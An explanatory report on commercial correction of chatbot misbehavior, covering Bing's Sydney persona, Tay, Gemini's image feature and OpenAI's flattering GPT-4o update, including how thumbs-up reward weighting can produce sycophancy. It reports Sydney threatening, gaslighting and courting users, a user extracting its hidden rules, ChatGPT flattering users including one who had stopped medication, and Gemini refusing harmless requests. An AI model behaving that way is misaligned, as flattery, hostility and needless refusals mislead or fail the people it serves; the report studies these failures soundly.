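# User backlash and commercial correction of visible chatbot misbehavior

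## How does a complaint about a chatbot lead to a change?

Companies change their chatbots constantly, sometimes within days of a public complaint. In April 2025, a user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports the exchange among complaints about an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

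No law required OpenAI to stop its product from praising bad business plans. The withdrawal is an example of *commercial correction*, which is a change a company makes to its chatbot because of the actual or expected reaction of users, customers or the public, not because a law requires it. The definition includes dropping a feature before launch because the company expects bad publicity. Outsiders rarely hear about such decisions, so the documented cases overrepresent faults that reached the public.

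*Misaligned behavior* here means behavior that departs from what the developer says it intends or from what users would want on reflection. The first criterion requires a stated intention. OpenAI provides one in its Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes as its formal framework for model behavior. The Spec discourages sycophancy, so the cereal reply is misaligned by the developer's own standard. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The second criterion is harder to apply, because people often enjoy flattery while they are getting it. It depends on what the same person would want from the chatbot if they were about to sign a lease on the cafe.

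### What sets a chatbot's behavior

A language model first learns from a huge body of general text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not yet behave like an assistant. *Post-training* is the training that follows, and it shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. The company first trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated kinds of response more likely and the lower-rated kinds less likely.

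The ratings come from *reward signals*, which are scores given to a model's answers in training to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI uses several signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company scores answers only on accuracy and on how much users like them. A candid answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for liking, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80 percent of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model toward flattery although nobody at the company asked for it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the same shift, in which the system comes to optimize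 for pleasing the customer immediately instead of helping the customer.

Some direct evidence suggests that habits of this kind come from post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examined five families of open models, where researchers can study both the base model and the finished one. The base models already treated a claim in the conversation as evidence and weighed it by who made it. Post-training made the models much firmer overall, but it also made them give up a stated answer when the user objected, at a rate unrelated to how firmly they had held it. Commercial models may differ, but the finding suggests that a lasting fix for this fault must include changes to post-training.

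A company can also change the *system prompt*, the standing instructions it places before every conversation, without retraining the model. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, explain that these instructions take precedence over the user's own. For example, if the system prompt forbids copyrighted content and a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse. Most companies keep the text confidential, but it often leaks. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published a line from the system prompt behind the flattering version of ChatGPT, which included the words "you adapt to the user's tone and preference". A model already inclined to agree might take this harmless-sounding instruction too far.

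A system prompt also has a limited reach. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a public page from the maker of the chatbot Claude, notes that updates to the prompt in its apps do not apply to the API, which other firms use to build products on the model. A fix to the consumer app can therefore leave those products unchanged.

Finally, a company can change limits and settings in the product around the model, such as caps on use, age restrictions or the amount of computing effort the model spends before it answers. In August 2025, OpenAI began reminding users to take a break during long sessions (*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). These reminders change how people use the chatbot without changing the model.

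### Hours, days and months

An edit to a system prompt can take effect at once because the prompt is text. Neumann and colleagues document several edits to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in a single week of July 2025. A *rollback*, which withdraws a new version and restores an earlier one, takes longer because the company has to move all of its traffic without breaking the service. New post-training takes longest. OpenAI responded to the cereal-cafe version by editing the prompt overnight and then rolling the version back over about 24 hours. More than three months later, it released GPT-5, which it had post-trained specifically to flatter less.

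(Post-training need not always take months. OpenAI had shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. Much of the delay presumably goes into finding out what went wrong, building a test for it and checking that the cure has not damaged something else.)

The fastest fixes usually have limited effects. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) described system prompts as a quick way to "patch" a model without the time and cost of further training, but warned that overly narrow prompts may fail on inputs their writers did not foresee. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's safety report on that model, says that system prompts are easy to modify but have a more limited effect than changes in post-training. After the rollback, experts told Fortune (2025) that fully fixing sycophancy would require substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

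Newer evidence complicates this a little, because it shows that a prompt patch can reduce sycophancy but also make models worse at giving validation where it is due. *FIGS* (2026) ran eight current models, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6, through 390 conversations designed to draw out sycophancy. With an ordinary prompt, failure rates ranged from 26.2 percent (Grok 4.6) to 64.4 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash). A system prompt that told the models to prioritize accuracy clearly lowered the rate for all eight. But the same instruction made them worse on 110 further scenarios that tested whether they still gave deserved validation. A model might, for example, lecture someone who had been right to trust their own judgment. Of the new failures, 51 percent were severe.

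*FIGS* also found that 94 percent of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, so a company that checks its overnight patch by reading single answers will miss most such failures.

### Exit, voice and the routes into the company

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of how customers respond when a product gets worse, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). They can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain, which he called *voice*. A subscriber who cancels ChatGPT and pays for a rival has used exit. Programmers used voice when they complained for six weeks in the spring of 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had got worse. The difference matters for repair because a company learns from a cancellation that something is wrong, but may also learn from a complaint what the problem is.

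The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer give chatbot users an unusually easy way to complain. A click takes little effort, but it doesn't tell the company the user's reason. The company can count the clicks as complaints, and it can also use them as a reward signal in post-training, which changes how the chatbot behaves. OpenAI has found thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it acknowledges that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. Training on the clicks can therefore make a chatbot more flattering as well as correct its faults.

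In an *A/B test*, a company gives some users a new version and others the old one, then compares their ratings and usage. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer side by side, and patterns of use. A/B tests are the main way a company measures the "expected reaction" in the definition of commercial correction before a public release. However, the tests detect only what the chosen measures record, and the users in them do not know that the company is asking them about qualities such as honesty.

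Companies also watch *engagement*, or how often and how long people use a product, using measures such as daily active users and return visits. When engagement falls, users are leaving or starting to leave. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, though some of its researchers struggled to see the point. OpenAI now says that it doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks, but that it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are reasonable evidence of usefulness when people use ChatGPT as a tool, but weaker evidence when they use it as a confidant, because a person may come back every day to something that does them no good.

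Users also post screenshots, which journalists pick up, and write to the company directly. These messages contain detail that no metric has, though they aren't always complaints. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails and asked colleagues to look into them. The company's strategy chief later said that this was how the new behavior came to the company's attention. Because the senders were delighted with ChatGPT, someone at OpenAI had to recognize that their praise pointed to a problem.

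Business customers and professionals have stronger complaints because they can often point to work that came out wrong. The Claude Code complaints still took weeks to resolve. Anthropic began investigating in early March 2026 but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its own staff's use of the tool nor its tests initially reproduced the problem. A lone user with a vague sense that a chatbot agrees too readily will presumably have more trouble getting a company to recognize the problem than these skilled users, who had a measurable grievance.

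Investors are even further from the conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe OpenAI as under enormous pressure to justify its valuation and the billions of dollars it needs, which means steadily increasing how many people use and pay for ChatGPT. This pressure can speed up a fix when a scandal threatens growth, but it can also discourage one if the fault keeps people coming back.

### Market pressure and legal pressure

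Regulators and courts can force a change that no customer has asked for. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law requires it, child exploitation material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Users then reported troubling conversations and the company faced a wrongful-death suit, and by November it had begun to search for suicide and self-harm as well.

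Legal and commercial pressure are hard to separate in this case. In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death sued OpenAI. In response, and before any court had ordered it to act, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations and said it was working to make the chatbot more supportive in a crisis. The suit gave OpenAI both legal and commercial reasons to act, because it threatened damages and also exposed the details, through the press, to users, business customers and investors.

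Upcoming rules can also make it hard to tell why a company made a change. Neumann and colleagues note that some companies have begun to publish their system prompts, in some cases after public pressure, while some governments have started to require disclosure from AI vendors. A company that publishes now may be responding to critics or preparing for regulation, and it will probably mention only the critics in its announcement. A workable test is whether the law required that specific change when the company made it. If it didn't, the change counts as a commercial correction, though fear of the law may have been part of the motive.

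### Four moments to watch

The meaning of "the company fixed it within days" depends on when the count begins and what qualifies as a fix. Four dates help clarify each case: when the fault began, when the public noticed it, when the company first mitigated it, and when a lasting repair arrived. The time between the first two dates shows how long the fault went unnoticed by the public. The time from public notice to first mitigation shows how quickly the company responded, and the time from then until the lasting repair shows how long users relied on a temporary fix.

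The Claude Code episode is a useful test case because the dates are public and the stakes were modest. The problem was the quality of a coding tool, and nobody accused Claude of misbehaving. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) traces the complaints to three product changes shipped between March and April, none of which altered the underlying model. Each change affected a different share of users at a different time, so people reported very different symptoms. One was a bug that deleted the record of the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed that bug on April 10.

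Six days after the April 10 fix, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make the model less wordy, limiting it to 25 words between actions and 100 words for most final answers. The Decoder reports that later testing found a 3 percent drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. InfoQ gives the same date for the resolution of all three problems. A record that ended with the April 10 fix would have missed the fault introduced by the new line.

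## How did Microsoft and Google respond to their chatbots' public failures between 2016 and 2024?

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, and first curbed its misbehavior ten days later by limiting how long people could talk to it. The start and repair of the fault are harder to date, because a user in India had complained of similar behavior almost eleven weeks before the launch, and the limit did not change the underlying model.

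### Ten days in February 2023

Microsoft (2023) presented the new Bing as a "copilot for the web" that would help with unanswered searches, which it estimated made up half of all searches. The chatbot could search the web while answering and ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft later confirmed was an early version of GPT-4. Only a limited group of testers had access. Microsoft had used the code name Sydney during development, and the name came to refer to the *persona*, or consistent character and tone, that testers encountered when conversations went wrong.

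Within a week, testers were posting screenshots. In one exchange that Fortune (2023) printed, Bing insisted that it did not believe the user and suggested that they admit the error and apologize, stop arguing, or come back "with a better attitude". Fortune also reported that Bing told a user who identified as a journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry". TheZvi's newsletter *AI #1* traced the start of the affair to Marvin von Hagen, who had tweeted the chatbot's hidden rules. Bing told him that its rules mattered more than not harming him.

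A spokesperson told Fortune that Microsoft expected mistakes during a preview and needed feedback to find them. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* gave a fuller account a little over a week after the launch. It said that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or outside "our designed tone". Microsoft assured readers that most of them would never run into this.

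In the same post, Microsoft reported that 71 percent of the feedback on Bing's answers was a thumbs-up, which suggests that ratings alone would not have alerted it to the problem. Most people were asking short questions and getting usable answers, so a rare but frightening failure in long chats barely affected the average. Long chats were also a promising source of engagement, and Microsoft was pleased with some of them. It mentioned two-hour sessions and said the product was finding a market in "social entertainment", a use it had not fully foreseen.

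The episode reached a much wider public on February 16, when the New York Times published a column by its technology writer. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) described a two-hour chat on the evening of February 14. He introduced Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind a person hides, and asked Bing to describe its own. Bing wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. It then listed hacking and spreading misinformation among its dark wishes. When it added engineering a deadly virus, a safety filter apparently deleted the message.

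After about an hour, Bing told Roose that its real name was Sydney and that it loved him. Roose replied that he was happily married, but Bing contradicted him and kept returning to the subject. When he asked for help buying a garden rake, Bing gave him sensible advice with links, then made more declarations of love.

The Times put the story on its front page. Mollman (2023) reports in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* that Microsoft and OpenAI hurried to reassure the public. Microsoft limited the chats one day after the column appeared.

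### What the cap did

In its February 17 post, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new conversation. The company said that the vast majority of users found what they wanted within 5 turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations ran to 50 or more messages.

Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that Microsoft had also barred Bing from discussing its own AI. When users asked about Sydney or the chatbot's feelings, it now politely declined to continue.

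These measures reduced the number of people who encountered Sydney, but they do not appear to have changed how the model would behave in a long conversation. A language model produces each reply from the text it is given, which includes the conversation so far. Clearing that text removes whatever was pushing the replies off course, but it does not retrain the model, and Microsoft did not claim to have done so. If the company had lifted the limit the next day, there is no obvious reason why another user who talked with Sydney for two hours and brought up Jung would have had a better experience than Roose.

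Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive who oversaw Bing, accepted much of this on Twitter. He called forced restarts the fastest method, though not the best. Fortune likewise reported on February 22 that Microsoft had curbed the emotional replies mostly by limiting conversation length. Nobody outside the company seems to have tested the same model with and without the cap, so the evidence for this is how the cap worked and what Microsoft said about it.

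### The users who wanted Sydney back

Some testers objected at once. Ars Technica found Reddit commenters complaining that Microsoft had "lobotomized her" and left "a shell of its former self", and TechYes' *Microsoft bing ai edge chatbot conversation limits* repeated their remarks. The word "her" suggests that at least some of them missed a character as well as a feature. When Parakhin polled his Twitter followers about raising the limits to 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day, about 94 percent of the 64 voters wanted more than that. He took the result as a clear signal, though a poll of his followers is poor evidence about Bing users in general.

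On February 21, 2023, four days after capping the length of Bing chats, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. The company said many users had asked for longer chats, and it now described the original trouble as "a handful of cases". It also promised to raise the limits further.

On March 8, Microsoft raised Bing Chat's limits to 10 turns per session and 120 per day. A Microsoft executive quoted by Digital Trends said that steady progress on quality had given the company confidence to expand. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reported the next increase, which again allowed conversations of the length at which Microsoft had first found the problem. The limits later rose to 20 and 200, according to Windows Central.

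(Safety was not the only reason for moving in small steps. Parakhin explained that longer sessions would need an additional call to a model to detect when the user had changed the subject. That would use up computing capacity and keep other people on the waiting list for longer.)

Microsoft also began to change the behavior itself. Around the start of March, it introduced a choice of tones: Precise for short, search-focused answers, Creative for longer and more descriptive ones, and Balanced for answers in between. According to Parakhin, the settings involved differently trained models as well as different prompts. The same release notes described changes to behaviors that had constrained replies unnecessarily or made them seem "defensive or adversarial". That wording could cover Sydney's hostility, the curt refusals that followed the cap, or both. Microsoft said it wanted replies to become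 "more engaging", so it was loosening its own restrictions as well as repairing the original fault.

### The complaint from India

On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney. It had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot said nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta offered to share screenshots, it said Gupta was "either delusional or paranoid".

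The prediction that nobody would listen held for about three months, until Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping firm Nomic, drew attention to the thread on February 20, 2023. He noted that the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, saw the same arguing and gaslighting in the thread that testers had just encountered in Bing. Microsoft's forum has since gone offline, but an archived copy of the thread survives.

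Mollman could not independently confirm that the quoted replies were authentic, and Microsoft declined to comment on them. But the company did confirm that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature, based on earlier models, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Futurism obtained a similar statement. The thread is probably genuine, because it would have been hard to fake a dated complaint that named the chatbot and reproduced its manner months before it became famous.

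Parakhin's recollections are not entirely consistent. In February 2023 he wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any complaints of this kind, which the forum thread contradicts. In a 2026 interview with the technology podcast Latent Space, he said that the Indian release went unnoticed for a long time, but also recalled users there complaining that the chatbot was gaslighting them. Most likely, some users complained, but their complaints did not reach anyone who could act on them. Gupta's complaint had gone to a support desk, while Roose's account appeared on the front page of the New York Times.

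This affects how much weight Microsoft's main defense deserves. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Satya Nadella, the chief executive, later made the same argument in remarks quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's GPT-4 helped Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella live a childhood dream*, saying the company had built safeguards first but could not do all of the alignment work before release.

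This claim has some merit. Before the launch, Microsoft had used a model to play a hostile user in thousands of simulated conversations, and Parakhin admitted that the simulated users were less inventive than real ones. But a small foreign trial outside the lab had apparently already revealed the problem, and the public launch added an audience that Microsoft could not ignore.

### Why Bing behaved this way

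Microsoft's explanation began with long conversations, in which the model could lose track of which question it was answering. Parakhin more precisely described a labeling fault, in which the model mixed up who had said what and started to continue the pattern of the exchange, or even to predict the user's next message instead of replying. If the user and the model were arguing, the model would therefore most likely keep arguing.

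This account has good support, since it comes from people with access to the logs and fits the fact that Roose had been chatting for an hour before the conversation turned to love. It does not explain every case, because von Hagen's exchange appears to have been brief and to have centered on material about him that Bing found on the web. Confusion over speakers also does not explain why the conversations so often turned to grievance or romance.

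Users' prompting explains some of that. Microsoft noted that the model tended to reflect the tone of the questions, and Scott described users teasing a model further down "a hallucinatory path". An essay in the AI Incident Database, which catalogs AI failures, compares the process to improvised theater, where each actor accepts a partner's premise and builds on it.

Roose's transcript supports this for the dark fantasies. He asked Bing to be "as unfiltered as possible", and it described what a shadow self would feel if it had one. He had also led up to the declaration of love somewhat, by telling the chatbot that he felt good about it and liked its vulnerability. But he then spent much of an hour trying to change the subject. Provocation therefore explains how the behavior started much better than why it persisted.

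The AI Incident Database essay reproduces lines from the hidden persona instructions, which identify Sydney as Bing's chat mode and specify how it should introduce itself. When asked about its rules, Bing told Roose that they helped it to be "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging". Neither passage calls for threats, and neither is fully reliable. Parakhin said that the leaked prompts were not genuine, because a genuine one would have included sample exchanges. Bing's answer is also uncertain evidence, because a model can invent a description of its own instructions.

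His 2026 interview is better evidence that the persona was partly deliberate. He said the team had put a lot of effort into shaping Sydney's personality, drawing on his earlier work on an assistant at the Russian company Yandex. He said Yandex had learned that a chatbot should be polite but "a little bit on edge", because "that draws people in". This is one man's memory three years later, when Sydney had become something of a legend, and he did not say how much the team relied on instructions and how much on training. If he is right, however, Microsoft had wanted a mild form of the behavior that later alarmed people. The threats and the courtship still count as misaligned by Microsoft's own standard, since it said at the time that they departed from its intended tone.

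The remaining explanation is incomplete post-training. OpenAI had warned Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing the model into Bing without further training, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. The Journal's sources said OpenAI expected inaccurate or bizarre replies and thought reducing them would take time. Some outside observers proposed that Microsoft had trained the model to imitate sample dialogues but skipped the reinforcement learning from human ratings that made ChatGPT much more even-tempered.

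This explanation is plausible because a model that has only imitated good conversations has had little practice at recovering from a bad one, so each odd reply makes another more likely. A Microsoft manager's description of the safety work mentioned fine-tuning, simulated attacks and filters, but not this kind of reinforcement learning. The claim that Microsoft skipped this stage remains unconfirmed, since the manager may have left it out and "fine-tuning" can mean several things. However, the reported warning makes it likely that the model needed more training than it got.

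These explanations are compatible, since an undertrained model with a deliberately edgy persona could behave well for five turns and badly after fifty. The cap addressed the number of turns, which Microsoft could change in a day.

The Indian tests make the source of Sydney's hostility less clear. According to Parakhin, the first version of Sydney ran on a model that Microsoft had developed with Nvidia, and OpenAI's came later. If Gupta was talking to a version without OpenAI's model, the hostility must have come at least partly from Microsoft's persona work or training dialogues. But Microsoft has not said which model was running in India that November.

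### Tay, 2016

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like an American teenager, on Twitter. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, including praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

Microsoft's first statement, which Mollman quotes, described Tay as a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". That made Tay sound like a child picking up bad language, which is probably only part of the truth. Tay would repeat whatever a user told it to repeat, which produced some of its most notorious posts, but others were its own replies.

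Two days after Tay's launch, Peter Lee, then a head of research at Microsoft, apologized and blamed some users for a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness the company had failed to anticipate. These users were therefore enjoying the trouble they caused, and the complaints came mostly from onlookers who could read Tay's public posts. Bing's conversations, by contrast, were private until somebody published a screenshot.

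Microsoft never repaired Tay for general use. The bot came back online briefly by accident a week later, flooded its followers with repetitive messages and went offline again. Its successor, Zo, launched on the messaging app Kik that December and avoided politics and religion. Scott said in 2023 that Tay had convinced Microsoft it had to solve these problems to avoid similar mistakes.

Microsoft withdrew Tay but kept the Bing chatbot running in 2023, and the difference in what it stood to lose seems at least as important a reason as any greater tolerance of bad behavior. Tay was an experiment with no revenue and no customers who depended on it, so withdrawing it did Microsoft little harm beyond embarrassment. The Bing chatbot was the company's best chance in years to take search users from Google, and most of its testers were satisfied. Microsoft responded to the bad press by limiting the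 length of conversations, which let it keep the product running.

### Gemini's pictures of people, 2024

Google's best-known chatbot failure of this period resulted from an attempt to avoid a different failure. In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard, which it renamed Gemini a week later. Users soon noticed that the feature varied people's ethnicity even when this was historically inaccurate. When asked for a German soldier from 1943, it produced images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and it made similar errors with popes and America's founders. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people.

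The complaints spread through mocking posts on X, formerly Twitter. Conservative commentators and Elon Musk, who owned X and a rival AI company, were prominent critics and accused Google of bias against white people. But people of any politics could see what was wrong with the soldiers. On February 22, Google paused the generation of all images of people but kept the rest of Gemini running.

The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for the product, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to look alike. Google had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless requests as sensitive.

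Earlier image generators had been criticized for stereotypes, such as showing mostly white men when asked for executives, and Google was presumably trying to avoid the same complaint. If so, the tuning was itself a commercial correction, and it went too far because Google applied a reasonable default to cases where it didn't fit.

Google could also pause Gemini's pictures of people with less disruption than Microsoft would have faced in withdrawing the Bing chatbot, since they were one feature among many. But the pause didn't affect Gemini's written answers, some of which had also caused offense. In a memo to staff the following week, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the offensive images and written answers "completely unacceptable".

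The lasting repair took much longer than Google had predicted. In late February, Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said he expected the feature back within a couple of weeks. It returned at the end of August with a new image model, Imagen 3, and at first only paying subscribers could make pictures of people.

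## Why did OpenAI release a flattering GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdraw it within days?

OpenAI released the update because its tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it, although some of the company's own specialists had said the new version felt wrong. It withdrew the update because users publicly ridiculed it after the full release.

OpenAI published a short account of the release and withdrawal on April 29, 2025 and a longer one on May 2, and the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for its investigation. These accounts agree on most points but differ on how clearly anyone had identified flattery as the problem before the launch.

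### The candidate called HH

By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley, who ran the product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, under him, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different recipes, hoping to improve its science, its coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They then ran an A/B test on some users with the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

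Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which specialists talk to the model for a while and judge whether it behaves as it should. A team member said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI's account is milder. The company acknowledged that some expert testers had found the behavior slightly off, but said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. However, three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to the Times, this was before the decision to launch. Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so employees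 may have raised the concern on Slack without making it a formal finding about HH.

The update had good test results, but a few experts disliked it. OpenAI chose to release it anyway, and a week later said this was the wrong decision.

The right choice was less obvious at the time. Lambert (2025), who writes about how companies train language models, estimates in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that a lab checks something like hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all of them favored HH. He adds that models often feel strange in ways that even experts struggle to pin down. OpenAI has not published how often the Model Behavior team had objected to earlier candidates and turned out to be wrong. Overruling the team was understandable if it complained about most updates, but much harder to excuse if it rarely complained.

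More safety testing of the usual kind would probably not have changed the outcome. Georgetown Law concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely, citing signs that the company was hurrying in early 2025, including a Financial Times report that it had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. But the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do, along with answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. A model could pass all of these while telling users that their ordinary ideas were brilliant. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so it had no bad score to weigh against the good results from other tests.

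### How thumbs-up ratings could produce flattery

OpenAI attributed the flattery to several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, which had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. The change it described most fully was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH said they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

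Users aren't present during training to rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the company needs a substitute for their ratings. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate model on past ratings to predict whether a user would approve of a new answer, then used the prediction as a score. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but it would be the natural method.

The earlier example with accuracy and liking showed that the weights can decide which answer wins. A similar calculation, again with invented numbers, locates the tipping point. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Let *w* be the share of the total weight that goes to thumbs, which leaves 1 − *w* for the main reward. The totals are:

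- candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.7*w* is greater than 0.2, which means when *w* exceeds about 0.29. At a weight of 0.25, the candid answer is still ahead, 0.70 to 0.675. At 0.30, the flattering answer is ahead, 0.69 to 0.68, even though the main reward is still higher for the candid answer and counts for more than twice as much as thumbs.

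The same numbers show how two harmless changes can do damage together. Set the weight on thumbs at 0.27, where the candid answer narrowly wins. Now suppose that a memory feature lets the chatbot flatter people about things they care about, which raises the flattering answer's thumbs score from 0.9 to 1.0. The flattering answer now wins by about 0.71 to 0.69. With no weight on thumbs, the memory feature would have made no difference to the scores, so an engineer who tested each change alone would have approved both. (This is only an illustration. OpenAI said that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.)

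Passing the tipping point makes a model more likely to flatter by degrees, rather than all at once. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the usual training objective, which maximizes reward while limiting how far the model departs from a fixed earlier version. If β is the strength of that limit, the ideal result multiplies the earlier model's odds of giving the flattering answer instead of the candid one by *e* raised to the power of the score gap divided by β. Suppose β is 0.05 and the earlier model chose flattery one time in ten. With a weight of 0.25 on thumbs ratings, training would reduce that to about 6 percent. With a weight of 0.5, it would raise it to about 69 percent. A modest change in the reward weights can therefore noticeably change the chatbot's behavior. OpenAI has not published its actual reward weights, so outsiders cannot tell how far past the tipping point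 HH was.

Better evidence that this happens in practice comes from other products. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a chatbot partly on a reward that predicted whether users would give a message a "Love" reaction. Messages that had received this reaction often contained affectionate goodbyes. The share of replies containing the word "bye" was 0.72 percent before this training, 2.0 percent with a moderate weight on the new reward and 2.8 percent with an aggressive one. With the aggressive weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye over and over. The researchers found that trying different weights effectively limited the problem, though they did not consider it solved.

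*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found similar problems in thumbs-up data. Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, so a model trained to predict clicks gave pleasantries high scores. Users also tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and click it when the chatbot gave a concrete answer, which made long answers look better than useful questions. When the team compared finished models, the predicted thumbs-ups agreed well with its main measure of quality. But training directly on the predictions caused problems, and the team ended up using them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

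The general hazard was already known in April 2025, since *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) had examined whether human preferences were driving chatbots to match users' beliefs.

Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of Model Behavior, said the flattery was unintentional in an online question-and-answer session that VentureBeat (2025) summarized. Lambert called the episode a training and evaluation error, and said that the people who train model behavior at AI labs were not considering user retention at all. He disagreed with a surprising number of respected people in AI who suspected that OpenAI had wanted a flattering ChatGPT and retreated only because people noticed.

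The Times investigation, published half a year later, makes that defense look incomplete. Nobody appears to have asked for flattery, but HH won its A/B test partly because it brought people back every day, which Turley's team considered an important measure. Retention therefore factored into the choice among candidates, even if the people who trained them never thought about it.

### From Thursday to Tuesday

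The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI expected people to find the update fairly subtle. Its *Model Release Notes* for April 25 mentioned changes to memory, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive. Altman announced that the update had improved both intelligence and personality, but The Decoder's launch coverage reported that he also admitted the model "glazes too much" (slang for excessive flattery) and promised a fix.

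Users started posting examples immediately. In one Reddit post, ChatGPT called a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reported that it warmly encouraged someone who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. The writer Tim Urban joked that he felt like Mark Twain after showing it some chapters of his manuscript. Other screenshots were more worrying. Georgetown Law cites a user who reported having stopped medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated the user for speaking the truth so clearly. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) includes an X post that compared the affair to Google's trouble with Gemini's pictures.

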